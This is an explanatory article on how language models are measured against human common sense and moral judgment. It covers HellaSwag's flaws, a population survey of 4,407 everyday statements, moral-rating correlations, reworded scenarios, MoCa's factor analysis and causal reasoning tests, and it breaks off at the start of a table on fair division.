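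A model that always gave the new majority's answer would score between 87% and 90% on these benchmarks, which makes higher scores hard to interpret. Yi 34B, an open model available at the time, scored 87.0% on the Social IQa sample and 86.1% on the CommonsenseQA sample. A model that scored 95% would agree with the answer key more often than a new panel of people does. It might have better judgment than the panel, but it might also have learned the habits of the ten people who wrote most of CommonsenseQA, or been trained on the answers. Differences between models near the top of the scale are therefore weak evidence about their common sense. Scoring a model against the whole spread of human answers would avoid this ceiling but would require many more annotations.

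### Audits of HellaSwag

Developers still use HellaSwag despite its well-known faults. Its predecessor, SWAG, challenged models for only months. *HellaSwag* (2019) reports that people scored 88% on SWAG and the best early models under 60%, until BERT reached over 86%. For the replacement, the researchers took descriptions from video captions and how-to articles, had an early GPT model write wrong endings, and kept those that fooled other models but not people. On HellaSwag, people scored about 95% and the models of 2019 less than 50%.

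Many of those machine-written endings now look flawed. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check all 10,042 questions of the public test set for faults, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of human annotators. The model found grammar or spelling errors in the wrong endings of 68.6% of the questions, but in only 24.1% of the right endings. In 85.1% of the questions, at least one wrong ending was utterly implausible on its own, such as a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl", which a model can reject without seeing the question. In another 8% of the questions, more than one ending was acceptable.

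Chizhov and colleagues then removed the questions, much as Li and colleagues had done, and found that on average 68% of a model's answers stayed the same. All ten models they tested correctly answered the same 18% of the questions without seeing them. Memorized answers are unlikely to be the main explanation, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong.

They conclude that the question text plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That is a stronger conclusion than the figure supports, because an answer can stay the same when the question and the endings both point to it. For example, Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, gave the same answer with and without the question 71% of the time, mostly because it was right both times. But it was right only with the question on 24% of items, and only without it on 2%. When OLMo 2, a model of the same size, was given all four endings together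 and had to pick one, only half of its answers stayed the same. The questions clearly affect the answers, but a HellaSwag score combines a model's use of them with its ability to spot bad writing.

In a version updated in 2026, the researchers ran similar checks on other benchmarks with a mid-sized model, Gemma 3 12B. On PIQA it got 86.4% with the question and 77.1% without it. On WinoGrande it got 58.9% with the question and fell to chance without it, which happened on no other benchmark in the comparison. This is partly because WinoGrande's options are single words, which contain little that could give the answer away.

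HellaSwag still appears in the technical reports of new models, including OLMo 3. Chizhov and colleagues concede that it remains useful as a rough engineering signal, because models that score above chance on it tend to be more capable. Repairing it would be difficult, because removing the faulty questions would eliminate most of those based on video captions and leave a narrower test made up largely of how-to instructions.

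## A survey of 4,407 everyday statements: models measured against a population

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, computational social scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, study common sense without assuming that every question has one right answer. Even a benchmark with a repaired answer key would make that assumption. For *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), they gathered 4,407 statements that somebody had treated as common sense and asked about two thousand people what they thought of them. In a study published in February 2026, Nguyen and colleagues, including Whiting and Watts, gave the same statements to 35 language models and compared each model with a population instead of an answer key.

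### Two questions about each statement

The statements came from seven sources.

| Source | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People asked for a claim about a given topic | 832 | "5 is a lot bigger than 1" |
| Books of aphorisms | 709 | "Chaos often breeds life when order breeds habit" |
| ATOMIC, a database of everyday events | 697 | "If max accepts the job then max intends to to be employed" |
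| US campaign emails | 668 | "Partisan politics and the democrats have held up real change" |
| People asked to complete a sentence | 630 | "If alex sees a bat he will poke the bat" |
| ConceptNet | 581 | "A ball is round" |
| News media | 290 | "A low covid positivity rate should allow for restrictions to be loosened" |

Liu (2024) points out in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on the study, that these statements were only candidates for common sense. Somebody had found each one self-evident, or at least plausible enough to use to persuade other people.

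In September 2022, Whiting and Watts recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept the 2,046 who said they had answered honestly and who had taken two short psychological tests. Each person saw 50 randomly chosen statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most people would. On average, 23 people rated each statement.

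A statement's *consensus* score measures how far its raters are from an even split. If *p* is the share who agree, consensus is 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, which is 0 when half agree and 1 when all agree or all disagree. The *awareness* score is the share of raters who correctly say which side the majority is on. *Commonsensicality* is the geometric mean of the two scores, √(consensus × awareness), so it is high only when both are high.

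In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, 19 of 22 raters (86.4%) agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", so consensus is 2 × (0.864 − 0.5), or 73%. Awareness is 95%, because 21 of the 22 expected most others to agree. The square root of 0.73 × 0.95 is 0.83, so the statement is 83% commonsensical in this group.

### How little a whole group shares

The median statement scored 70%. Commonsensicality was highest for plainly worded, factual statements about everyday physical reality, according to the study's abstract (reprinted in National Affairs' *Who Knows*). Raters systematically overestimated how many others agreed with statements about religion, but on average they were almost exactly right about technical topics, according to the University of Pennsylvania project page.

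Whiting told Penn Today that a person's age, education or political leaning made little difference to how commonsensical they were. Social perceptiveness did make a difference, and one of the two psychological tests measures it by asking people to read emotions from photographs of eyes.

Whiting and Watts also wanted to know how many beliefs a large group holds in common. They looked for sets of people who held the same beliefs about the same set of statements and had the same expectations about what other people believed. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* explains that nobody could rate all 4,407 statements, so Whiting and Watts trained a statistical model on the existing ratings, only about 1% of the nine million possible, to predict the missing ones.

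The researchers then sampled 50 statements ranging from low to high commonsensicality. Liu reports that only about 8% of people shared the same beliefs on a quarter of them, and almost nobody did on half of them. These figures are probably too high, because the statistical model tended to overestimate agreement.

According to the abstract, "collective common sense is rare". That is true of whole sets of beliefs, but people can still largely agree on each belief. Suppose 81% of people give the usual answer to each of twelve statements, and answers to different statements are independent. Then only about 8% of people will give the usual answer to all twelve (0.81¹² ≈ 0.08).

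### Models as survey respondents

Nguyen and colleagues asked each model the same two questions about every statement, in separate chats so that one answer could not influence the other. They instructed the model to start with "yes" or "no" and took whichever word had the higher probability as its answer.

Each person or model also gets three scores. For a respondent, consensus is the share of statements on which their own answer matches the human majority. Awareness is the share on which they correctly predict that majority, and commonsensicality is again the geometric mean of the two. The median person scored 79.4%. The table lists some of the models.

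| Model | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | January 2024 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
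| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% |

Of the 35 models, 25 fell below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Some small models with freely available weights matched much larger ones. Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, slightly outscored Falcon-180B, which is about sixteen times its size.

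Within most model families, larger models scored higher, with an average gain of 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size. Meta's LLaMA-2 was an exception, as the smallest version scored 75.0%, the middle one 46.5% and the largest 63.5%. Scores did not correlate significantly with how often users prefer a model in side-by-side chats (*r* = 0.22), but that comparison included only 24 models and could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

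GPT-5's low score comes mainly from consensus, or agreement with the majority, on which it ranks 25th of the 35 models. It ranks 11th on predicting what the majority thinks, and GPT-4 Turbo ranks second. These models often seem able to predict what most people would say but give a different answer.

### What a rank among people means

The percentiles are easy to misread because each person rated only 50 statements. Nguyen and colleagues made the comparison fair by scoring the model on the same 50 statements as each person, but with so few statements, both scores are imprecise.

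As a rough calculation, if everyone had exactly the same common sense, with a 79.4% chance of matching the majority on any statement, their scores on 50 statements would still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points. Mixtral-8x22B's score would vary by about as much from one set of 50 to the next. If the two scores varied independently, Mixtral would outscore about 64% of these identical people, almost exactly the study's figure. With enough statements per person, it would outscore all of them.

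Real people do differ in common sense, as the link with social perceptiveness indicates, and the calculation does not account for some statements being harder than others for everyone. It still shows that ranking ahead of 64.5% of people is not good evidence that the other 35.5% have better common sense than the model. The same caution applies to models a few points below the median, such as GPT-5, whose gap of 3.7 points is equivalent to about two statements in 50.

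People also have an advantage, since each person's own vote helps to decide the majority. When the researchers counted each model's answer as a vote too, the models' scores rose by one to two points and their ranking hardly changed.

### Simulated populations

Social scientists have begun to use language models in place of survey participants. They ask one model the same question many times and treat the answers as those of a population of simulated people, called a "silicon sample". Nguyen and colleagues tested this use separately. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, they count 700 of every 1,000 simulated people as agreeing. They can then calculate each statement's consensus, awareness and commonsensicality for this simulated population as they did for people.

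In the population simulated with GPT-3.5, 95% agree that experience is imperative to run a country, but only 40% expect others to agree. The statement's consensus is 90% and its awareness is 40%. Its commonsensicality is 60%, compared with 83% among people.

Across all 4,407 statements, scores from the three best simulated populations (Falcon-180B, Flan-T5-XXL and Mixtral-8x7B) correlated with the human scores at between 0.41 and 0.43. The study's baseline, the correlation between two halves of the human sample, was 0.60. That baseline implies a noise ceiling of about 0.87, which the study does not report. Falcon-180B explained 17% of the variation in human scores, while a perfect predictor could explain about 75%. A regression that combined all 35 models explained 36%, roughly half of what is possible.

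The same kinds of statement often scored highly with people and with the models' simulated populations. People found facts about nine points more commonsensical than opinions, and literal statements more commonsensical than figures of speech. Flan-T5-XXL's simulated population was almost indistinguishable from people on all six such contrasts. Gemini Pro 1.0's reversed two of them, with figures of speech scoring higher than literal statements, and abstract statements higher than those about daily life.

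Correlating the two populations' statement scores can miss disagreement between them, because a statement's score does not depend on whether the group accepts or rejects it. If all people accept "A ball is round" and all simulated people reject it, and both groups know their own majority, the statement scores 100% in each. This would count as perfect agreement in the correlation. The respondent scores in the previous table do not have this problem, because they measure each answer against the human majority.

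### Why certain models make poor populations

Many of these statements divide people almost evenly, but most of the models put nearly all their probability on one word. Nguyen and colleagues think the likely cause is fine-tuning, both the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and the training that rewards answers people like. Rewarding a model for one good answer tends to stop it from giving others. This is useful in an assistant, but it makes a population simulated with the model too uniform.

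The study cannot confirm this explanation, because all 35 models had instruction training and there were no earlier versions to compare them with. Flan-T5-XXL and Falcon-180B also had instruction training, but their scores were spread more evenly, so the narrowing seems to depend on how developers do the training.

A model's certainty also affects the statement scores, in a way that has little to do with common sense. If a model always gives its answer a probability of 100%, every statement has a consensus score of 100%. The awareness score is then 100% if the model gives the same answer to both questions and 0% if it doesn't. Commonsensicality is therefore also 100% or 0%, depending only on whether the two answers match. Scores for Mixtral-8x7B, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Opus tended to cluster at these extremes.

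This may explain why the correlation with people fell across OpenAI's models, from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.24 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.13 for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o predicted the human majority more often than GPT-3.5 did (77.9% against 75.4%). A model can get better at predicting the majority's answer while expressing less accurately how many people share it.

Even well-spread probabilities would be ambiguous. A 70% probability of "yes" could be an estimate that seven in ten people agree, or it could reflect the model's own uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no theory justifies the first reading, and rely on earlier studies in which such probabilities approximated opinion survey results.

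### How much depends on the prompt

The researchers worried that the models' answers might be biased toward what the user seemed to want, so they tried another prompt on three models. They told each one that it was an independent participant in an academic survey and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsensicality, original prompt | 76.8% | 80.6% | 75.2% |
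| Commonsensicality, survey prompt | 63.7% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
| Correlation with people, original prompt | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with people, survey prompt | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the survey prompt, GPT-4o moves from below the human median to above it, and does better than GPT-3.5 instead of worse. Changes this large make it hard to accept Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the models were probably already answering as independent participants. Nobody knows how the other 32 models would have ranked with this prompt, so the finding that small open models rival the large commercial ones may be partly due to the original wording.

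Taking the first word as the answer creates another difficulty, because the probability of that word can be a poor guide to the view the model goes on to express. In replies printed in the study's supplement, GPT-4o sometimes responded to the aphorism "One must discard the prejudice that the truth must be something tangible" with "No" and then wrote that it tended to agree. When the researchers asked it to explain itself before answering, it never ended with "no" in 100 attempts.

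Other replies suggest that GPT-4o interprets the statements more strictly than people do. It sometimes rejected "People open a window when they feel hot", explaining that some people would turn on a fan or the air conditioning. A person who agrees with the statement also knows about fans, but presumably takes it to describe what people often do. If so, the model and the person disagree about what the sentence claims rather than about the facts.

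If this habit of strict reading is common, it could explain some of the low scores among newer models. On the 1,602 statements that raters classed as factual, GPT-4o scored 76.2% and GPT-5 scored 77.8%, while Qwen2-72B, an open model, scored 84.8%. GPT-5 is unlikely to know fewer everyday facts than Qwen2-72B. But nobody has checked how many of GPT-5's mismatches come from strict reading, so this explanation remains a guess.

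GPT-5 is the only model in the study from after 2024, so the results mostly describe an older generation of models. It is a reasoning model, meaning its developers trained it to write out intermediate steps before answering, but the researchers told it to leave out any explanation or reasoning.

### Thin majorities, slogans and one pool of workers

The human judgments also have a weakness: even with about 23 raters per statement, the majority view can depend on who happened to be asked. For example, 12 of the 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". If the same share of the whole population agrees (57%), most people in a new sample of 21 would still disagree about a quarter of the time.

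More than a third of the statements are aphorisms, lines from campaign emails or claims from the news, and a sensible person has no obvious reason to accept most of them. One of the campaign lines is "We should sign up for the mailing list". Half of the raters were Democrats and a quarter were Republicans, so whether a majority agrees with a party slogan depends partly on who took the survey.

However, the aphorisms do not explain why the newer models score low. GPT-5 scored about the same on literal statements (75.6%) and figures of speech (76.1%). The difference is larger for small models such as Falcon-7B, which scored 68.6% on literal statements and 57.0% on figures of speech.

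Almost all the people recruited lived in the United States. About 80% of the final sample were white, and more than 60% had at least a four-year college degree. Whiting and Watts found that such characteristics hardly affect a person's score, but the score measures how often someone agrees with the majority of this particular sample. A sample drawn elsewhere might have different majorities, so the same answers could earn a different score.

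### Is dissent a lack of common sense?

Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" and correctly predicted that most people would agree. Its disagreement lowered its consensus score, although plenty of sensible people think the saying is false. Counting every departure from the majority as a defect seems to equate common sense with conformity.

Nguyen and colleagues measure common sense relative to a community, as the sociological conception does, so they would answer that they do not claim the majority is right. A researcher can repeat the calculation for any other community. Nguyen and colleagues also say that the scores describe what people and models believe and are not evidence about how either thinks.

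This answers the charge that the majority may be wrong. Another problem is that the community itself doesn't share the belief. By the study's formula, a statement that 12 of 21 people accept has a consensus score of 14%. It is barely common sense in this population, so rejecting it can hardly show a lack of common sense, yet it counts as much towards a respondent's score as a unanimous statement does. Weighting each statement by its consensus would fix this without new data. *Common to Whom?*, a 2026 study of regional common sense in India, instead set a minimum by instructing GPT-4 to pick question topics from knowledge that at least 70% of a cultural group would share.

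The objection applies less to awareness than to consensus. Someone who doubts the saying about showing up, but knows that a colleague probably believes it, will not misunderstand the colleague who quotes it. For a model that has to work with people, predicting the majority opinion is arguably more useful than sharing it, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 do relatively well at predicting it.

### Beyond the United States

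Whiting and Watts named other cultures as a natural next step, according to Penn Today. The closest work so far, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), uses different questions. It compares models with the answers of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who took a survey in one of 41 translated versions. They rated how appropriate each of 15 everyday behaviours would be in each of 10 situations, using a six-point scale.

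The study found that models understate how much these norms differ between societies and get part of the pattern wrong. Models may therefore narrow the differences between countries as well as the range of answers within one country, which Nguyen and colleagues observed, though the causes may differ. A model could give nearly unanimous answers for each society and still capture the differences between societies, or give varied answers that are much the same everywhere.

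The survey's participants were not typical of their societies either. On average, 70% of each society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. The researchers compared three measures of values from the survey with nationally representative surveys and found correlations across societies of 0.73 to 0.85. Student samples can evidently preserve much of the difference between countries, at least for values such as belief in God, even when they poorly represent the views of a whole country.

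## Causal and moral stories: agreement scores and the factors behind them

Moral psychologists often collect judgments much as the survey of everyday norms did, by asking participants to read about an act, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from being hit by a car, and rate how moral it is. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) compared people's average ratings of 464 such descriptions from five published papers with ratings from GPT-3.5 and found a correlation of 0.95.

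The researchers had doubted that a language model could match human moral judgments. An earlier model had scored 0.79 at predicting whether people consider an act immoral, but it didn't grade how immoral the act was. GPT-3.5 also did better than Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral judgments. In the one dataset where the researchers could separate participants by gender and age, GPT-3.5's correlation with each group's judgments stayed above 0.93. They called the result "just one anecdote", but it led them to ask whether models could stand in for people in psychology experiments.

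Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that the model's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones. A correlation of 0.95 means that a straight-line fit using the model's ratings accounts for about 90% of the variance in people's average ratings (0.95² ≈ 0.90), not that 95% of the answers matched. How impressive that is depends on how much the acts differ from one another.

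### How a wide range of acts raises the correlation

Suppose a researcher invents a set of acts, half of them good and half bad. On a scale from −4 to 4, people's ratings average 3 for the good acts and −3 for the bad ones, so the variance between the groups, *B*, is 9. Ratings also vary within each group, because people think some bad acts are worse than others. In this example, the variance within groups, *W*, is 0.5.

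Now suppose a model's ratings have the same two averages and the same spread within each group, but its ordering of the acts within a group has nothing to do with people's. The covariance between the two sets of ratings is *B*, since only the difference between groups is shared. Each set has a total variance of *B* + *W*, so the correlation is

*r* = *B* / (*B* + *W*) = 9 / 9.5 ≈ 0.95

This model can distinguish good acts from bad ones but not bad acts from worse ones. A cruder model that rated every good act 3 and every bad act −3 would have an even higher correlation, √(9/9.5), or 0.97.

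The example is invented and does not show that GPT-3.5 behaved this way. Testing whether a model does requires computing the correlation separately for the good acts and the bad ones. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) published ratings in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that make this possible for 30 of Dillion's scenarios and a newer model, GPT-4o-mini. Over all 30, the model's ratings correlate with people's at 0.99. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation is about 0.56 among the 14 bad acts and about −0.1 among the 16 good ones, though these figures are rough because both groups are small. A rule that gave one rating to every good act and another to every bad act would also reach 0.99 on this set, so the overall correlation is not evidence that the model makes any finer distinctions.

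Correlation also doesn't measure exaggeration. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two models, including the GPT-3.5 version that Dillion and colleagues used, with average ratings from 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This is partly because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere on the scale, while a single person would probably also use only a few numbers.

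### Changing the meaning with a word

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models did well on these scenarios because similar descriptions are common in their training data. They rewrote each of the 30 to change its meaning while keeping most of the words. For instance, in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", they changed "shame" to "shave".

The 374 US-based participants rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times each. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Both people and models were warned in the instructions that some of the behaviour would seem strange and that surprising words were not errors.

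| | Average shift after rewording | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

When a scenario's wording changed, people's ratings moved about five times as far as GPT-4o-mini's. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, the average human rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. When shaming an elder became shaving an elder, people's average rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4o-mini's ratings did sometimes change more. Its rating of a person who sets traps rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when the victims were rats instead of stray cats.

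The shifts are better evidence than the fall in correlation. Rewording removed most of the gap between good and bad acts, which shrank the standard deviation of people's average ratings from about 2.9 to 1.3. A narrower range of ratings lowers the correlation even if a model's judgment is no worse.

Human ratings of the reworded scenarios are also a poorer benchmark. Some of the scenarios are bizarre, like closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". People disagreed more about the reworded scenarios, and the typical standard deviation among raters rose from about 1.6 to 2.2. Some participants may have missed the changes. The average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" was 1.76, well on the ethical side, though a few participants may have imagined a good reason for it.

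Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning. Their evidence is strong for the two OpenAI models but mixed for Llama and Centaur. For the latter two, the correlation between original and reworded ratings did not differ significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests. But a further test found a difference between people and each model, because separate lines relating original to reworded ratings fitted the data significantly better than a shared line. None of the four is a reasoning model, and newer models may well respond to the changed words.

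### MoCa and its three-way agreement score

Rewording shows that a model overlooked something, but not which features of a situation it responds to. Psychologists have spent decades identifying the features that affect people's judgments. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; a different Nie from the one behind ChaosNLI) builds on that work with a dataset of stories from 24 psychology papers. It contains 144 stories about what caused an event and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible.

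In one causal story, a merry-go-round horse can support only one child. Suzy is sitting on it when Billy, who is not allowed to get on, climbs up anyway, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. When asked whether Billy caused it to break, people tend to say yes. Both children's weight was necessary, but only Billy broke a rule, and people often see the rule-breaker as the cause.

The researchers labelled each story with the factors it contained. The causal factors include whether an event was abnormal, whether it broke a rule or merely an expectation, and whether someone acted or failed to act. The moral factors include whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the person used physical force or benefited from the act.

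For each story, 25 people in the United States or Britain answered yes or no. The researchers labeled a story "yes" if more than 60% said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They classified the models' answers in the same way and counted how often the labels matched. GPT-4 had the highest agreement, at 43.1% on the causal stories and 41.9% on the moral ones.

Guessing at random among three labels would match about a third of the time, so these scores are poor. The moral-story scores are even less impressive given that 29 of the 62 stories are ambiguous. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would score 46.8%, better than GPT-4. The scoring also made ambiguous stories hard for chat models, because a model's single answer to each story counted as "ambiguous" only if it expressed uncertainty. A model that always answered yes or no could match at most 33 of the moral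 stories, or 53%.

The human labels are uncertain too, because only 25 people judged each story. For the unambiguous stories, Nie and colleagues also report the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a randomly chosen "yes" story than to a randomly chosen "no" story, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.74 on the moral stories and 0.61 on the causal ones, so it had picked up part of the human pattern.

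MoCa also tested the GPT-3.5 version that had the 0.95 correlation in Dillion's study. On the moral stories, it agreed with people 20.2% of the time and scored 0.61 on the measure for unambiguous stories. Three-way agreement and correlation are different measures, but the contrast probably comes mainly from the items. Dillion's items include acts such as yelling at a waiter, which most people can instantly rate as bad. MoCa's moral stories are dilemmas in which someone must harm a few people to save others, so being able to tell kind acts from cruel ones is little help to a model.

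### The average marginal component effect

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and concluded that evaluations focus mainly on matching human judgments of curated scenarios. A single agreement score cannot show what led to a mismatch. To investigate this, the MoCa researchers used the average marginal component effect, a measure from political science and other fields where researchers vary several features of a case at once. It is the average rate of "yes" answers to stories with a given attribute, minus the rate for stories with the opposite attribute.

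The following four stories and their percentages are invented. In each, a person causes harm to save others, and the question is whether this was permissible.

| Story | Would the harm have happened anyway? | Role of the harm | People saying yes | Model's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Side effect | 85% | 85% |
| B | Yes | Means | 45% | 75% |
| C | No | Side effect | 55% | 45% |
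| D | No | Means | 15% | 15% |

Harm is a means if the plan depends on it, as when someone pushes a man in front of a trolley to stop it. It is a side effect if the plan would work without it, as when someone diverts the trolley to a track where a man is standing.

Among people, the average is 65% for inevitable harm (A and B) and 35% for avoidable harm (C and D), so the effect of inevitability is 30 percentage points. For the model, this effect is 80 − 30 = 50 points. The effect of the harm being a side effect (A and C compared with B and D) is 70 − 30 = 40 points for people and 65 − 45 = 20 points for the model.

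Under MoCa's three-way scoring, the model agrees with people on three of the four stories, and this 75% would be far higher than any real model's score. But inevitability affects the model's judgments more than the role of the harm does, while the reverse is true for people. The model and people could easily disagree on new stories that combine these features differently.

The calculation works here because every combination of attributes appears once. Without story B, the effect of inevitability among people would rise from 30 points to 50 (85 − 35), though nobody's judgment had changed. In the only remaining story with inevitable harm, the harm would also be a side effect, so the estimate would mix the two effects. Researchers can avoid this in an experiment by combining attributes at random. MoCa's stories came from papers with different aims and designs, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge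 that their estimates may be biased as a result.

### Factors that models weighed differently

In the causal stories, people were about 25 points more likely to call an event the cause if it was abnormal. An event can be abnormal because it breaks a rule, like running in a hallway where running is forbidden, or because it is merely unusual, like David coming home at four when he usually arrives at six. People tend to give more weight to broken rules. GPT-4 and Claude 1 did too, but GPT-3.5 and the first ChatGPT model gave much more weight to unusual events.

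The models also differed from people, and from one another, in how their judgments depended on who benefited from a harmful act. People found such an act more permissible if it also saved the person who carried it out. Claude 1 seemed to share this tendency, while GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more permissive when only others benefited. Close agreement with people is not always the goal, and the researchers point out that this difference may be welcome, since a machine has no life of its own to save.

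Earlier psychology experiments found that people are more willing to accept harm as a side effect than as a means. No model's judgments clearly differed between the two. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, like people, less likely to judge harm acceptable when it involved direct physical force, such as pushing someone.

A model might ignore a factor because it cannot identify it or because it gives it little weight. The researchers tested this by showing an earlier version of GPT-3.5 the relevant passage and asking which attribute it contained. The model identified the type of norm correctly 97.3% of the time, so its successor's preference for unusual events over broken rules probably comes from how it weighs them. It distinguished means from side effects correctly only 57.9% of the time, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. That earlier model, at least,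 may have shown no preference between the two because it could not tell them apart.

GPT-4 does not seem to have misread the stories when its answers differed from people's. The researchers asked it to explain 20 of these answers, and none of the explanations contradicted the facts of the story. GPT-3 Curie, a small model, contradicted the facts in 11 of 20 explanations. These explanations led the researchers to suspect that the larger models applied fixed moral principles regardless of the circumstances.

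The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that would bring the models closer to people. Telling an earlier GPT-3.5 version to answer as a "consequentialist", someone who judges acts only by their results, raised its agreement on moral stories from 32.3% to 40.4%. In a story set in the Second World War, however, participants overwhelmingly refused to kill five children to save hundreds of others, so the higher score does not show that people are consequentialists. The prompt may have raised the total because the model's answers then matched people's in many other stories.

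Models and people also weigh attributes differently in the Moral Machine experiment, where the characters and circumstances really do vary at random. Participants decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that GPT-4 models mostly had the same preferences as people, but much stronger ones. The effect of a character's gender on being spared was 0.4 for the models and 0.1 for people, and the effect of obeying the law was 0.6 for the models and 0.3 for people. The models' preference for humans over animals, and for larger groups over smaller ones, exceeded 0.9, compared with 0.6 among people.

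PsyPost reports a study in which language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when rewording left the situation logically identical. A general tendency to answer "no" would lower a model's agreement score, but it would mostly cancel out of an average marginal component effect, because that measure compares one set of the model's answers with another.

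### Causal judgments with written reasoning

The models MoCa tested are now several generations old. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20 later models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on causal problems that 48 New York University students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each problem has two independent causes of one effect, such as rain and a sprinkler that can each make a lawn wet. The students and the models estimated the probability of one event, from 0 to 100, after learning about the others.

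If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it has probably rained. If the sprinkler was on, rain is less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet lawn. This is called explaining away, and its strength is the difference between the two estimates of the chance of rain. The students' estimates differed by only about 10 points out of 100, while most models' estimates differed by much more.

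People also tend to treat independent causes as if they were related. The problem describes rain and the sprinkler as independent, so if nobody has looked at the lawn, knowing that the sprinkler was on should not change the estimate for rain. The students changed their estimates anyway, while most models did not.

The researchers asked for each estimate both as a bare number and after step-by-step reasoning. For models whose bare numbers matched people poorly, writing out the reasoning improved the match, up to a rank correlation of about 0.85. In many models, it also made explaining away even stronger, which moved them further from the human pattern. Rank correlation measures only whether two sets of estimates come in the same order, so a model can put the 11 problems in nearly the same order as people without making the same errors.

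The students' weak explaining away may not be entirely an error. Dettki and colleagues fitted each respondent's answers with a formula for the probability of the effect:

Pr(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)^*C*₁ (1 − *m*₂)^*C*₂

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the causes, and *b* is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose the lawn is wet, and rain and the sprinkler each occur half the time. Someone who assumes that either one always wets the lawn and nothing else can (*m* = 1, *b* = 0) should be certain it rained if the sprinkler was off, and 50% sure if the sprinkler was on, a difference of 50 points. Someone who thinks each cause works only 60% of the time and that dew or a neighbour's hose might also wet the lawn (*m* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3) should answer about 71% and 55%. This difference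 is only about 15 points, even though the reasoning is correct.

The fitted values are consistent with this explanation, since most models relied more heavily on the stated causes than people did and gave less weight to others. The instructions did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, and the researchers concede that people and models may have understood the problem differently. However, unmentioned causes of wet grass cannot explain the students' error about independence.

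### Fairness judgments and newer models

*Fair Like Us?*, the 2026 study of fair division, also reports similarly strict rule-following. Each of its 150 participants imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. They learned what each item was worth to them and what they would receive, then said whether they would accept their share or swap it for another pirate's. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions in the same order.

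In one example, the participant values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together. This share is proportional because it is worth more than a quarter of the total ($59). It is also envy-free if the participant values no other pirate's share at more than $73. Researchers also use weaker standards because ten objects often cannot be divided in a way that meets the strict ones. One weaker standard allows envy if removing a single item from the other pirate's share would eliminate it.

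| Model | Advanced reasoning model | Individual answers matched | Majority answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
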